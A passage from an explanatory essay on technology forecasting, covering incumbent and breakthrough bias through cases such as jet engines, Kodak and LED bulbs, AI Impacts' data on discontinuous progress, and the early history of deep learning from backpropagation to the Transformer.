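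This would explain why computing forecasts did well even though Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies have more uncertain costs. A forecaster can predict that something will happen by 2000 without knowing its exact price that year. Albright's result therefore supports using trends to forecast whether a fast-improving technology will become practical, but it is weaker evidence that trends make forecasts accurate in general.

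The list also can't show whether Kahn and Wiener underrated existing technologies. They overrated many new ones, but because they were listing innovations, they had little reason to describe how much ordinary products would improve.

### Nuclear power and other missing failures

Experts can overestimate steady improvement, as they have with nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of American nuclear electricity generally doubled or tripled over the period they examined, while expert forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Gambhir and colleagues report that more recent forecasts also overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power but underestimated those for offshore wind.

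One possible reason is that nuclear plants are large and complicated, so manufacturers build few of them and have fewer chances to improve. Solar panels are small, and factories make millions. Gambhir and colleagues review studies that find faster learning in smaller units and in simpler or more standardised designs. Meng and colleagues found that formulas' cost forecasts for 2030 are lower than experts' for such modular technologies and higher for less modular ones. If the formulas are right again, experts have underestimated the difference between the two kinds of technology, rather than progress as a whole.

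Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen. That choice suits a study of improving technologies, but they made it using the full record, which a past forecaster wouldn't have had. Someone choosing between reactors and solar panels in 1970 needed to know which would improve. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various datasets made little difference to their results, but that doesn't show how restoring the 13 would affect them.

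Even the original collection consists mostly of technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, and few people keep such records for a product that fails. In Farmer and Lafond's sample, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials. Researchers' own choices can make the problem worse. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (2024), Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues criticise forecasters for selecting data in ways that bias results and for fitting models too closely to the past.

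### Expecting too little and expecting a breakthrough

The studies of energy costs are a weak test of breakthrough bias because they mostly assess forecasts for one technology at a time. Someone who underestimates how much a technology's cost will fall may not expect any invention to replace it. The energy modellers who predicted slow progress in solar power, for example, could have been equally pessimistic about its rivals.

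*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017), by Jeffrey Funk, comes closer to a direct test. Funk reviewed the forecasts of *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine that publishes lists of "breakthrough technologies", and concluded that they had been poor, with few of its choices finding large markets. He suggested that the editors probably paid too much attention to new science, and would have done better to follow components, such as computer chips, that had been improving rapidly for decades. This explanation is close to breakthrough bias. But a magazine has an obvious reason to favour surprising inventions, so its choices may reflect what its readers enjoy more than what its editors expected.

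## When was it a mistake to trust the existing technology?

Forecasters have also trusted established technologies that were about to lose their markets. Before the Second World War, many engineers expected aircraft engines to advance through small improvements to the piston engine, but by about 1950 most new fighters were jets. Film photography and the incandescent bulb later lost their markets too. These are the famous examples of incumbent bias, though some look like weaker evidence when one checks the wording and dates of the forecasts.

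### Piston engines and jets

A turbojet works like the core of a turbofan. Its turbine drives only the compressor, and all its thrust comes from the hot gas it expels. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards assessed jet propulsion for the US Air Service. According to NASA's *Engines and Innovation*, a history of one of its laboratories, he concluded that at the highest speeds of the day, about 250 miles per hour, a jet would burn five times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller. He also thought it would be too heavy and complex to fly, and recommended against further research.

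Jets really were wasteful at 250 miles per hour, but they waste less energy as aircraft fly faster. If an aircraft flies at speed v₀ and its exhaust leaves the engine at speed v₁, the propulsive efficiency is 2v₀ / (v₀ + v₁). With an exhaust speed of 1,250 miles per hour, this is 33 percent at 250 miles per hour and 57 percent at 500. Ordinary propellers are much more efficient than jets at 250, but they lose this advantage near the speed of sound. Anyone forecasting which engine would work better therefore also had to forecast how fast aircraft would fly.

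They also had to forecast how good compressors and turbines would become. Suppose a perfect turbine would produce 100 units of power and a perfect compressor would use 60 of them, leaving 40 for propulsion. If each is 70 percent efficient, the turbine produces 70 units and the compressor needs 86, so the engine can't keep itself running. There are 5 units left over at 80 percent efficiency and 23 at 90 percent. Modest improvements in the parts can turn a useless engine into a good one. Frank Whittle, the British air force officer who applied to patent a turbojet in 1930, thought experts were wrong to treat the low efficiencies of existing turbines as inevitable. The experts who later set limits for optical lithography made a similar mistake.

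Another well-known forecast was better than its reputation. In 1933 Roy Fedden, an engineer at the Bristol Aeroplane Company, published an article titled "Next Decade's Aero Engines Will Be Advanced But Not Radical". NASA calls his prediction "wide of the mark". A jet designed by the German physicist Hans von Ohain first flew in August 1939, but jet fighters didn't enter service until 1944. If Fedden meant the engines that aircraft would use over the next ten years, he was right. He was more clearly wrong to expect that a radically different engine would probably appear in cars first.

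### The committee of 1940

The most quoted error comes from a committee on gas turbines, the family of engines that includes the turbojet. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), went to the Secretary of the Navy in June, ten months after von Ohain's jet had flown in secret. As usually quoted, the report put a gas turbine's minimum weight at 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with about 1.1 for an aircraft's piston engine. The committee concluded that the turbine was hardly feasible for aeroplanes, because nobody could come close to the piston engine's figure with existing materials.

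However, the Navy had asked about ships, and the committee was not hostile to the new technology. Simpson and Sawyer (1950), in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, recount that it recommended a naval gas turbine programme, including a test engine that could run continuously at 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit.

The committee seems to have been picturing a ship's engine. Its weight estimate is close to the 16 pounds per horsepower that Simpson and Sawyer give for a destroyer's steam machinery, which has to last for years. They note that a life of 500 hours was acceptable for an aircraft turbine, which could therefore be much lighter. By 1950 they thought turbines adapted from aircraft engines would weigh no more than about 2 pounds per horsepower.

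Horsepower is also an awkward measure for a jet, because the same thrust delivers more power at higher speed. Germany's Jumo 004, the engine of the Messerschmitt Me 262 fighter, weighed about 1,600 pounds and produced about 2,000 pounds of thrust. At 500 miles per hour, that thrust delivers 2,000 × 500 / 375, or about 2,700 horsepower. The engine therefore weighed about 0.6 pounds per horsepower, or somewhat more after allowing for the thrust that jets lose at speed and altitude. For a jet aircraft, the committee's estimate was too high by a factor of roughly twenty.

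### Could science have warned them?

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant argued that aerodynamic theory had provided a warning, because it implied that aircraft could approach the speed of sound, where propellers would fail. He called this a "presumptive anomaly", meaning that the existing technology still works, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that something radically different will work much better. Constant thought the inventors of the turbojet acted on this knowledge while most engine makers did not.

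NASA's history disputes this account of the inventors' motives. It finds little evidence that the propeller's problems at high speed influenced Whittle or von Ohain, and suggests that the turbojet's simplicity attracted them. It credits them with seeing past the habits of engineers trained on car engines. But Whittle wrote in a flight-school essay that planes would one day fly in the stratosphere at 500 miles per hour, according to Invention & Technology's *The Jet Plane Is Born*. This gives Constant some support, since Whittle was at least thinking about speeds that would be difficult for propellers.

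The explanation that outsiders see further is also biased by hindsight, because people remember the outsiders who were right. Vladimir Pavlecka, who had helped build a metal airship, is much less famous, though he had been working on a gas turbine in America since 1933, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*.

A forecaster can use Constant's idea whatever the inventors were thinking. At a conference in Rome in 1935, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight at and beyond the speed of sound. Von Ohain later said it "should have scared the hell out of" the engine makers. *Exploring Unknown Technology* describes how aircraft near the speed of sound lost lift and sometimes became uncontrollable, so designers had to change the airframe as well as the engine.

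Presumptive anomalies can also mislead, as the supposed limit on optical lithography did. A scientific warning of this kind is reliable only if nobody can change the numbers it is based on.

### Incumbents left out of the room

In 1941 Vannevar Bush, who chaired the government's aviation research committee, set up a committee on jet propulsion. He deliberately excluded the makers of piston engines, apparently because they had a stake in the existing technology, and brought in three makers of steam turbines.

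All three companies chose axial compressors, which push air through successive rows of blades and were familiar from steam turbine work. Whittle and von Ohain had used the simpler centrifugal type, which flings air outwards from a spinning disc. Axial compressors eventually prevailed, but the blades in these early designs kept vibrating and breaking, and only one of the three designs flew before the war ended. Leaving out the incumbents removed one source of bias, but the newcomers also favoured the technology they knew.

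Some supporters of the jet were too optimistic. General Henry Arnold, the head of America's army air force, visited England in April 1941. He heard there that in ten years no fighters would have piston engines, and that in fifteen years no aircraft would. He wrote that he had seen too many inventions that were going to "completely revolutionize everything", and that he was enthusiastic but not "super-enthusiastic". The forecast was about right for new fighters, but in 1956 most airliners still had piston engines, and many light aircraft have them today.

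The first jets also needed a lot of improvement. America's first jet fighter flew in October 1942 and could reach 410 miles per hour, but Invention & Technology reports that the best American piston fighters could beat it. Engineers then refined the jet for decades. By one estimate, the Boeing 747's engine, which dates from 1966, would have been 70 percent heavier if built with 1958 technology.

### The rate that forecasters leave out

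Incumbent bias can come from the same mistake as breakthrough bias, which is to project improvement in one technology but not the other. Suppose the incumbent costs 1.00 and gets 2 percent cheaper every year, while the challenger costs 3.00 and gets 15 percent cheaper. A forecaster who ignores the challenger's improvement will expect the incumbent to cost 0.82 in ten years and the challenger to still cost 3.00. The challenger will actually cost 3 × 0.85^10, or about 0.59.

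The challenger draws level when 3 × 0.85^t = 0.98^t, so t = ln 3 / ln(0.98 / 0.85), or about 7.7 years. Changing the rates gives quite different answers:

| Challenger's yearly fall in cost | Incumbent's yearly fall in cost | Years until costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 12.9 |
| 15% | 2% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 2% | 5.4 |
| 15% | 6% | 10.9 |

This error is the reverse of the one in the earlier example of a moving target, where the forecaster ignored the incumbent's improvement. Someone could make both errors in different markets without generally preferring old or new technology.

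The calculation assumes that the new technology keeps getting cheaper before it can compete, which usually requires somebody to buy it at three times the price of the existing one. A forecaster therefore needs to know who those early customers might be.

### Film and digital cameras

Kodak is the usual example of a company that trusted its old product for too long. In 1975 one of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera that recorded 0.01 megapixels and took 23 seconds to store each picture on a cassette tape. When managers asked when such cameras would compete with film, he estimated 15 to 20 years. He had assumed that consumers would want about 2 megapixels, 200 times as many as his camera had. If the pixel count doubled every two years, cameras would reach 2 megapixels in about 15 years.

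In 1981 Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, led a study that concluded the company had about ten years to prepare for digital photography. Two-megapixel consumer cameras arrived around 1999. Worldwide demand for colour film peaked in 2000 and fell by more than 90 percent over the next decade, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

Both forecasts were too early about when digital photography would become competitive, which is the opposite of incumbent bias. Kodak failed mostly in how it responded to the warning. It launched a new film format, Advantix, in 1996, and stopped making most of the cameras for it in 2004. It also sold many digital cameras, but they earned far less than film had. Even a firm with a perfect forecast might have struggled to replace film's profits.

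### Light bulbs

Lighting is a better example because a company publicly forecast that refinement would save the old technology. In February 2007 GE announced an improved version of the incandescent bulb, which makes light by heating a filament. GE aimed to sell it by 2010 at 30 lumens per watt, about twice the efficiency of an ordinary bulb, and eventually to reach about four times, matching compact fluorescent lamps. It suspended the project in 2008 to concentrate on light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which make light by passing a current through a semiconductor.

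Roland Haitz, a scientist at Agilent Technologies, had already observed in 2000 that the cost of a given amount of light from LEDs was falling tenfold every decade, or about 21 percent a year. In 2012 Philips began selling an LED replacement for the 60-watt incandescent bulb that produced more than 90 lumens per watt, at a list price of $60. The following year Cree offered a 60-watt replacement for about $13. Philips had designed its bulb to meet the strict rules of a government competition, so only part of the price difference reflects falling costs.

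Governments were considering bans on inefficient bulbs, which gave GE a reason to promise a better one, so its announcement wasn't a neutral forecast either. Efficiency rules later helped LEDs by removing many of their cheapest competitors from shops.

The LED also needed years of refinement before it succeeded. Researchers demonstrated a red LED in 1962, but white light for homes needed an efficient blue one, which arrived only in the 1990s. The blue LED was a breakthrough in materials, but it took about another twenty years of falling manufacturing costs and improving efficiency before LED bulbs became an ordinary purchase.

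### Do technologies follow S-curves?

In *Innovation* (1986), Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, offered a way to spot the danger. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent improving it. Progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches a natural limit, so the curve looks like a stretched S. A new technology starts lower on its own curve but may have a higher limit. Foster argued that leading firms keep spending on the old technology after its curve flattens, while attackers make rapid progress with the new one.

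The main difficulty is recognising the flat part of the curve in time. Optical lithography seemed close to its limit for decades. A curve may also flatten because people have stopped working on the technology, as refiners did with thermal cracking once they had catalysts. The replacement then causes the slowdown, but plotting performance against time instead of effort makes the slowdown look like the cause of the replacement.

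Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the idea in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using the performance records of 14 technologies in four markets, including lighting and computer memory. Most of the technologies didn't follow a single S-curve, but stayed at the same performance for long periods and then jumped. New technologies sometimes performed better than old ones from the start, and the performance curves of two competing technologies could cross several times or never.

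An S-curve could have misled forecasters about lamps. In an article on disruption, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. Then, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. A forecaster who had declared arc-discharge lamps the winner when they pulled ahead would have been wrong.

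Fourteen technologies in four markets are a small sample, and a single measure of performance can miss what buyers care about. Sood and Tellis also plotted performance against time, so their results are stronger evidence against forecasting with S-curves than against Foster's claim about effort. The practical objection still holds, because forecasters usually have dates but rarely know how much effort everyone will put in.

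### Why capable firms miss the challenger

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, explained in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) how well-run firms can lose to a worse product. In his data for 1981, an 8-inch disk drive held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte, while a new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte. The established drive makers sold mainly to minicomputer makers, who had no use for the smaller drive. But it cost $2,000 instead of $3,000 and fitted into a desktop computer. Sales to desktop makers paid for improvements until the small drive was good enough for minicomputers too.

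A new technology that can't yet compete with the existing one may find its first buyers among people the existing one doesn't suit. Weisenbach (2005) points out in *The Perfect Storm for Disruptive Technologies* that PCs found a ready market among small business owners, who neither needed nor could afford a mainframe's power. A forecaster who asked only existing mainframe customers would have missed these buyers.

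Critics mainly question how often this happens. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven matched all four elements of his theory. *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2021) adds that disruption isn't inevitable when a new technology arrives, since the old one may survive for a long time and some customers use both.

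The theory is also hard to apply in advance. In 2007 Christensen said it predicted that Apple would not succeed with the iPhone, because the phone improved on existing handsets and their makers would be motivated to match it. He later said he had failed to see it as a challenger to the laptop. The theory led him into incumbent bias because he compared the iPhone with other phones instead of laptops.

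Henderson and Clark gave a different explanation in 1990, which was that firms can overlook architectural innovation, the rearrangement of familiar parts. Firms tend to organise their engineers around the parts, so one team works on lenses and another on alignment, and the teams learn to discuss only the connections that mattered in the old design. When Canon introduced a new machine for printing chips, engineers at its American rival Kasper studied it and dismissed it as a copy of their own machine. They had missed how Canon's redesign made the parts work together more accurately.

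The argument is persuasive about Kasper, but Henderson and Clark tested it in only one industry, and it is easier to label an innovation architectural after established firms have failed. It also explains the failure of firms better than the failure of technologies. Optical lithography survived even though several companies that made its machines didn't.

### Does a threat make the old technology improve faster?

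The sailing-ship effect, in which an incumbent improves faster under threat, could delay a crossing. Firms with factories and skilled workers tied to the old product have a reason to spend more on improving it, and they may borrow parts or materials from the challenger. In the table above, raising the incumbent's yearly cost reduction from 2 percent to 6 percent would delay the crossing by about three years.

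In 2002, John Howells questioned whether the effect exists. He re-examined the historical cases and argued that people had often attributed improvements to the threat from a new technology when they had other causes. He also argued that firms facing a superior technology may do better to switch to it. To demonstrate the effect, one would have to show that the old technology improved faster than it would have without the new one, and that firms were responding to the new one.

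Gas lighting illustrates the difficulty. A few years after Edison's electric bulb, the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle, a fabric coated with metal compounds that glows brightly in a flame. It gave gas lamps several times as much light from the same fuel. The timing fits the sailing-ship effect, but Welsbach's invention came out of his research on rare-earth elements. Piston aircraft engines also improved greatly after the first jets flew, but engineers had an urgent reason to improve them anyway because of the Second World War.

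Given later findings by De Liso and colleagues, Howells's doubts may go too far for sail and steam, the original case. But steam was improving too. A steamship has to carry its own coal, which leaves less room for cargo on long voyages. Suppose a ship can carry 3,000 tons of coal and cargo and needs 1,500 tons of coal for a voyage. If better engines cut its coal use by two-thirds, roughly what marine engineers achieved over the second half of the nineteenth century, it can carry 2,500 tons of cargo instead of 1,500. Sailing ships kept some of the longest routes into the twentieth century but lost most of the others to steamships that worked on the same principle as those of 1850 and burned much less coal.

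## How often does progress jump ahead of its trend?

Steamships took decades to overtake sailing ships, but sometimes a single advance, called a discontinuity, is worth many years of progress at the previous rate. Large discontinuities are rare even in records where people have looked for them, so extending the existing trend is usually a sensible forecast. Still, a jump can be so large that even a small chance of one noticeably raises the average of the possible outcomes.

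### Counting years of progress

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched the history of other technologies for abrupt progress. To measure how many years a jump was ahead of the trend, they divided the gain by the previous yearly rate of progress, then subtracted the years that actually passed.

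Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvins. That gain of 58 kelvins would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so progress jumped 140 years ahead of its trend.

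If a measure grows by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, the calculation uses doublings. Over roughly a thousand years, the energy released per kilogram of explosive rose from about half to about twice that of TNT, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, which is about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at that rate. With more exact dates and values, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 under the other trends the researchers tried.

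Measuring jumps in years makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. A tenfold improvement equals about 1,660 years of progress if performance doubles every 500 years, but less than seven years if it doubles every two, as the number of components on a chip has done. The chip industry could therefore make enormous gains without jumping ten years ahead of its trend.

### Ten large jumps

To find technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends, AI Impacts asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for images of graphs with abrupt rises, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. This produced about ninety suggestions. The researchers examined 38 trends for which they could find data. Twenty of these jumped more than ten years ahead of trend at least once, and 15 jumped more than a hundred years ahead.

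Many of these jumps were less impressive than they sound. Columbus's second voyage, for example, comes out 1,465 years ahead of the trend in Atlantic crossing speeds, but there is hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend, and called those that were "robust". Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century:

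| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
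| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

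The researchers found that the arrival of penicillin did not push the decline in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its trend, partly because deaths were already falling fast. They also found no ten-year jump in telecommunications performance, particle accelerator energy or chess program ratings.

On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend. The other 86 percent came from smaller or less clear-cut steps, even though the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to jump. This is decent evidence that most measured progress doesn't come from large jumps, but the rest wasn't necessarily refinement, because a new working principle that improved performance only slightly would count towards the 86 percent.

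### A sample chosen for its jumps

About a third of the trends contained a large robust jump, but AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere sought a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big" and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent.

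Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia entries and his own judgement, and suspected that his interest in jumps led him to see too many. Earlier work by AI Impacts gives that suspicion some support. It covered eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, while Sempere thought a big jump was plausible in nearly all eight. Three in eight is roughly the one-third he had guessed, but eight cases are too few to be conclusive.

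The yearly rate is more useful for forecasting. Across AI Impacts' trends, the chance of a large robust jump averaged about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 1 percent over a decade. Sempere also got about 0.1 percent a year, but only by combining his guess of one-third with an estimate of how long technologies take to jump. The true rate for a typical modern technology could easily be several times higher or lower.

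### The choice of measure and trend

The *Great Eastern*, a British iron steamship, shows how much the size of a jump depends on what one measures. The ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend in tonnage but, according to Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, only about 40 years ahead in length. Both figures can be right because a ship that is twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the volume.

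The size of the jump also depends on which curve is used for the earlier trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in and assumed that their size grew by a constant percentage. Its *Historic trends in ship size* notes that a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth keeps rising, also fits the warships well. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early. But the curve makes the impossible prediction that ships would be infinitely large by about 1869, so any ship launched in 1858, however large, could be at most 11 years early.

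Even a real jump in one measure may leave usefulness or cost unchanged. The first transatlantic telegraph was thousands of years ahead of the trend for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, according to Grace (2020) in *Discontinuous progress in history*, so messages of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship.

Nuclear weapons may not have produced explosions more cheaply than TNT at first. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. In 1946, the same explosive energy from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 counting an equal share of the cost of developing and producing the first nine. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. Weapons that the United States planned in 2013 would cost very roughly $400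 for the same energy, so any large saving probably came from later development.

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. That seems plausible, but many of the feature jumps come from ships and tall buildings, so a few unusual histories may explain much of the difference. Either way, base rates from records of height and size may mislead forecasters interested in cost.

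### New principles without jumps

A technology based on a new principle often performs worse at first than the established one. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam power was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Korzekwa's main exception is the atomic bomb, which had to work as a weapon from the start because its designers were at war. He didn't check the pattern systematically, and he gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of his four proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

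The laser sped up progress in the years after its invention. The greatest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the first laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Over 15 years, the old rate would have multiplied intensity by less than three, while the new rate multiplied it by about a billion.

Superconductors followed a similar path. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, so a ceramic that reached 35 kelvins in 1986 was a great surprise, yet it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The 140-year jump came a year later, from another ceramic in the same family.

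Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress to follow. But sparse data may explain some of the pattern. If growth speeds up shortly after one data point and the next comes twenty years later, the faster growth will look like a single leap.

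### Jumps without new principles

A jump can also come from building something familiar on a much larger scale. The *Great Eastern* had some new features, such as a double hull, but other ships already had iron hulls and steam engines. It was far larger than those ships mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted it to be and investors paid for it. There was never enough traffic for a ship of that size, and it lost money. About forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, may be a similar case. Its barrel needed frequent replacement and it could reliably hit only a target the size of a city, so other armies may have had little reason to build one earlier.

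Spending can also compress many small improvements into a short time. Sempere counts radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it a little at a time over several versions during the Second World War. Governments funded so much work in parallel that a few years brought progress that might have taken decades. The atomic bomb had both causes: it used a newly discovered source of energy, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Forecasters need to track spending as well as research to anticipate such jumps.

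The sudden jump in the transatlantic speed record in 1919 had a third cause. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster, but they didn't affect the record until they had the range to cross the ocean. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to fly the 1,600 miles or so across, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The modified bomber that finally made the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner.

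Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must first reach thousands of miles per hour. Grace argues that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that weapons would cross the Atlantic much faster once rockets had the range. Someone who extended only the record for ships and aircraft would not have predicted the jump.

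### Giving the jump its own probability

These cases suggest making three estimates instead of one. The first is an extension of the incumbent's trend, with a margin for the usual errors of such extrapolations. The second is a forecast for the challenger based on its own trend, including when it will pass any threshold that keeps it out of the market. The third is the probability of a jump that neither trend implies.

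Suppose the incumbent's performance is 100 and improves by 2 percent a year, so that it reaches 122 in ten years. A challenger now at 40 improves by 15 percent a year and will reach 162, but has only a 25 percent chance of being on sale by then. A forecaster also allows a 5 percent chance of a jump to 1,000, which would be about 106 years ahead of the incumbent's trend. A 5 percent chance is well above the roughly 1 percent per decade that AI Impacts' data suggest, so it needs a specific justification, such as heavy new government spending.

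| Outcome in ten years | Probability | Best performance available |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent is on sale | 70% | 122 |
| The challenger is on sale | 25% | 162 |
| A large jump has happened | 5% | 1,000 |

The median is 122, the value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The mean is 0.70 × 122 + 0.25 × 162 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 176. The jump contributes 50 of those points despite its low probability, and the outcome has a 95 percent chance of being below the mean. If the probability of a jump were 1 percent and the incumbent's were 74 percent, the mean would fall to about 141 and the median would stay at 122.

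The median can also change abruptly when the outlook has hardly changed. If the challenger's chance of being on sale rose from 44 to 46 percent and the incumbent's share fell from 51 to 49 percent, the median would jump from 122 to 162. Publishing all three outcomes with their probabilities avoids this problem. If only one number is allowed, the median minimises the expected size of the error, while the mean minimises the expected squared error and so gives more weight to a rare but very large miss.

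This makes breakthrough bias harder to detect. Two forecasters could agree on every number in the table, yet one could publish 122 and the other 176. Nineteen times out of twenty, the second would seem to have expected too much from new technology. In the remaining case, the first would seem to have trusted the incumbent too much. Checking whether 5 percent was the right probability would take many such forecasts, because even with twenty independent ones there is a 36 percent chance of no jump.

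## Did deep learning advance through a few breakthroughs or many small gains?

Measurements of progress in deep learning, the approach behind most of today's AI, only partly support the usual account of a few large jumps. One design change, the Transformer, seems to account for most of the efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023, but largely because developers ran it with vastly more computing power. Most other changes to the networks brought small gains, and better training data may have mattered more than those changes.

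### Neural networks and training compute

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a network to recognise pictures, a computer runs a picture through it, compares the answer with the correct label, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times. A language model learns in a similar way, by predicting the next word in a text. Deep learning means using networks with many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

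Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^20 operations and the new one needs 5 × 10^19, the gain is 2×. In theory gains multiply, so a 2× gain and a 3× gain combine to make 6×. Applying the same method to a bigger network, with more data and computing power, is scaling and doesn't count as a gain.

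### Three landmarks

The first landmark is backpropagation, which works backwards from the last layer of a network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that it let networks learn useful features without people designing them. But Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos had developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

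Training also kept improving after 1986. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt that network in 2022. He kept it the same size but used modern training techniques, and its error rate fell by 60 percent.

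The second landmark is AlexNet, with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 to 25.8 percent between the first two contests. At that rate, AlexNet's improvement on the previous year's winner would have taken about four years, although two contests are hardly enough to establish a trend.

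Little in AlexNet was new in principle. It was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, a design that went back to Kunihiko Fukushima's work around 1980 and to LeCun's digit reader. Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled the ImageNet pictures, over a million of them for the contest, and paid online workers to label them. Krizhevsky trained the network on two video-game graphics cards, using software Nvidia had released in 2007 that let programmers run other calculations on such cards. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with convolutional networks on graphics cards. AlexNet was a breakthrough in the sense that it was an unusually large step, and that step came from combining existing parts at the right size.

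The Transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is closer to a change of working principle. The leading language models of the time were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a 1997 design that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. A Transformer draws information for each word directly from other words, a process called attention, so the computer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added attention to a translation network in 2014, and the Google researchers showed that a network could work without the running memory. They also used shortcuts between layers that other researchers had developed for image recognition in 2015.

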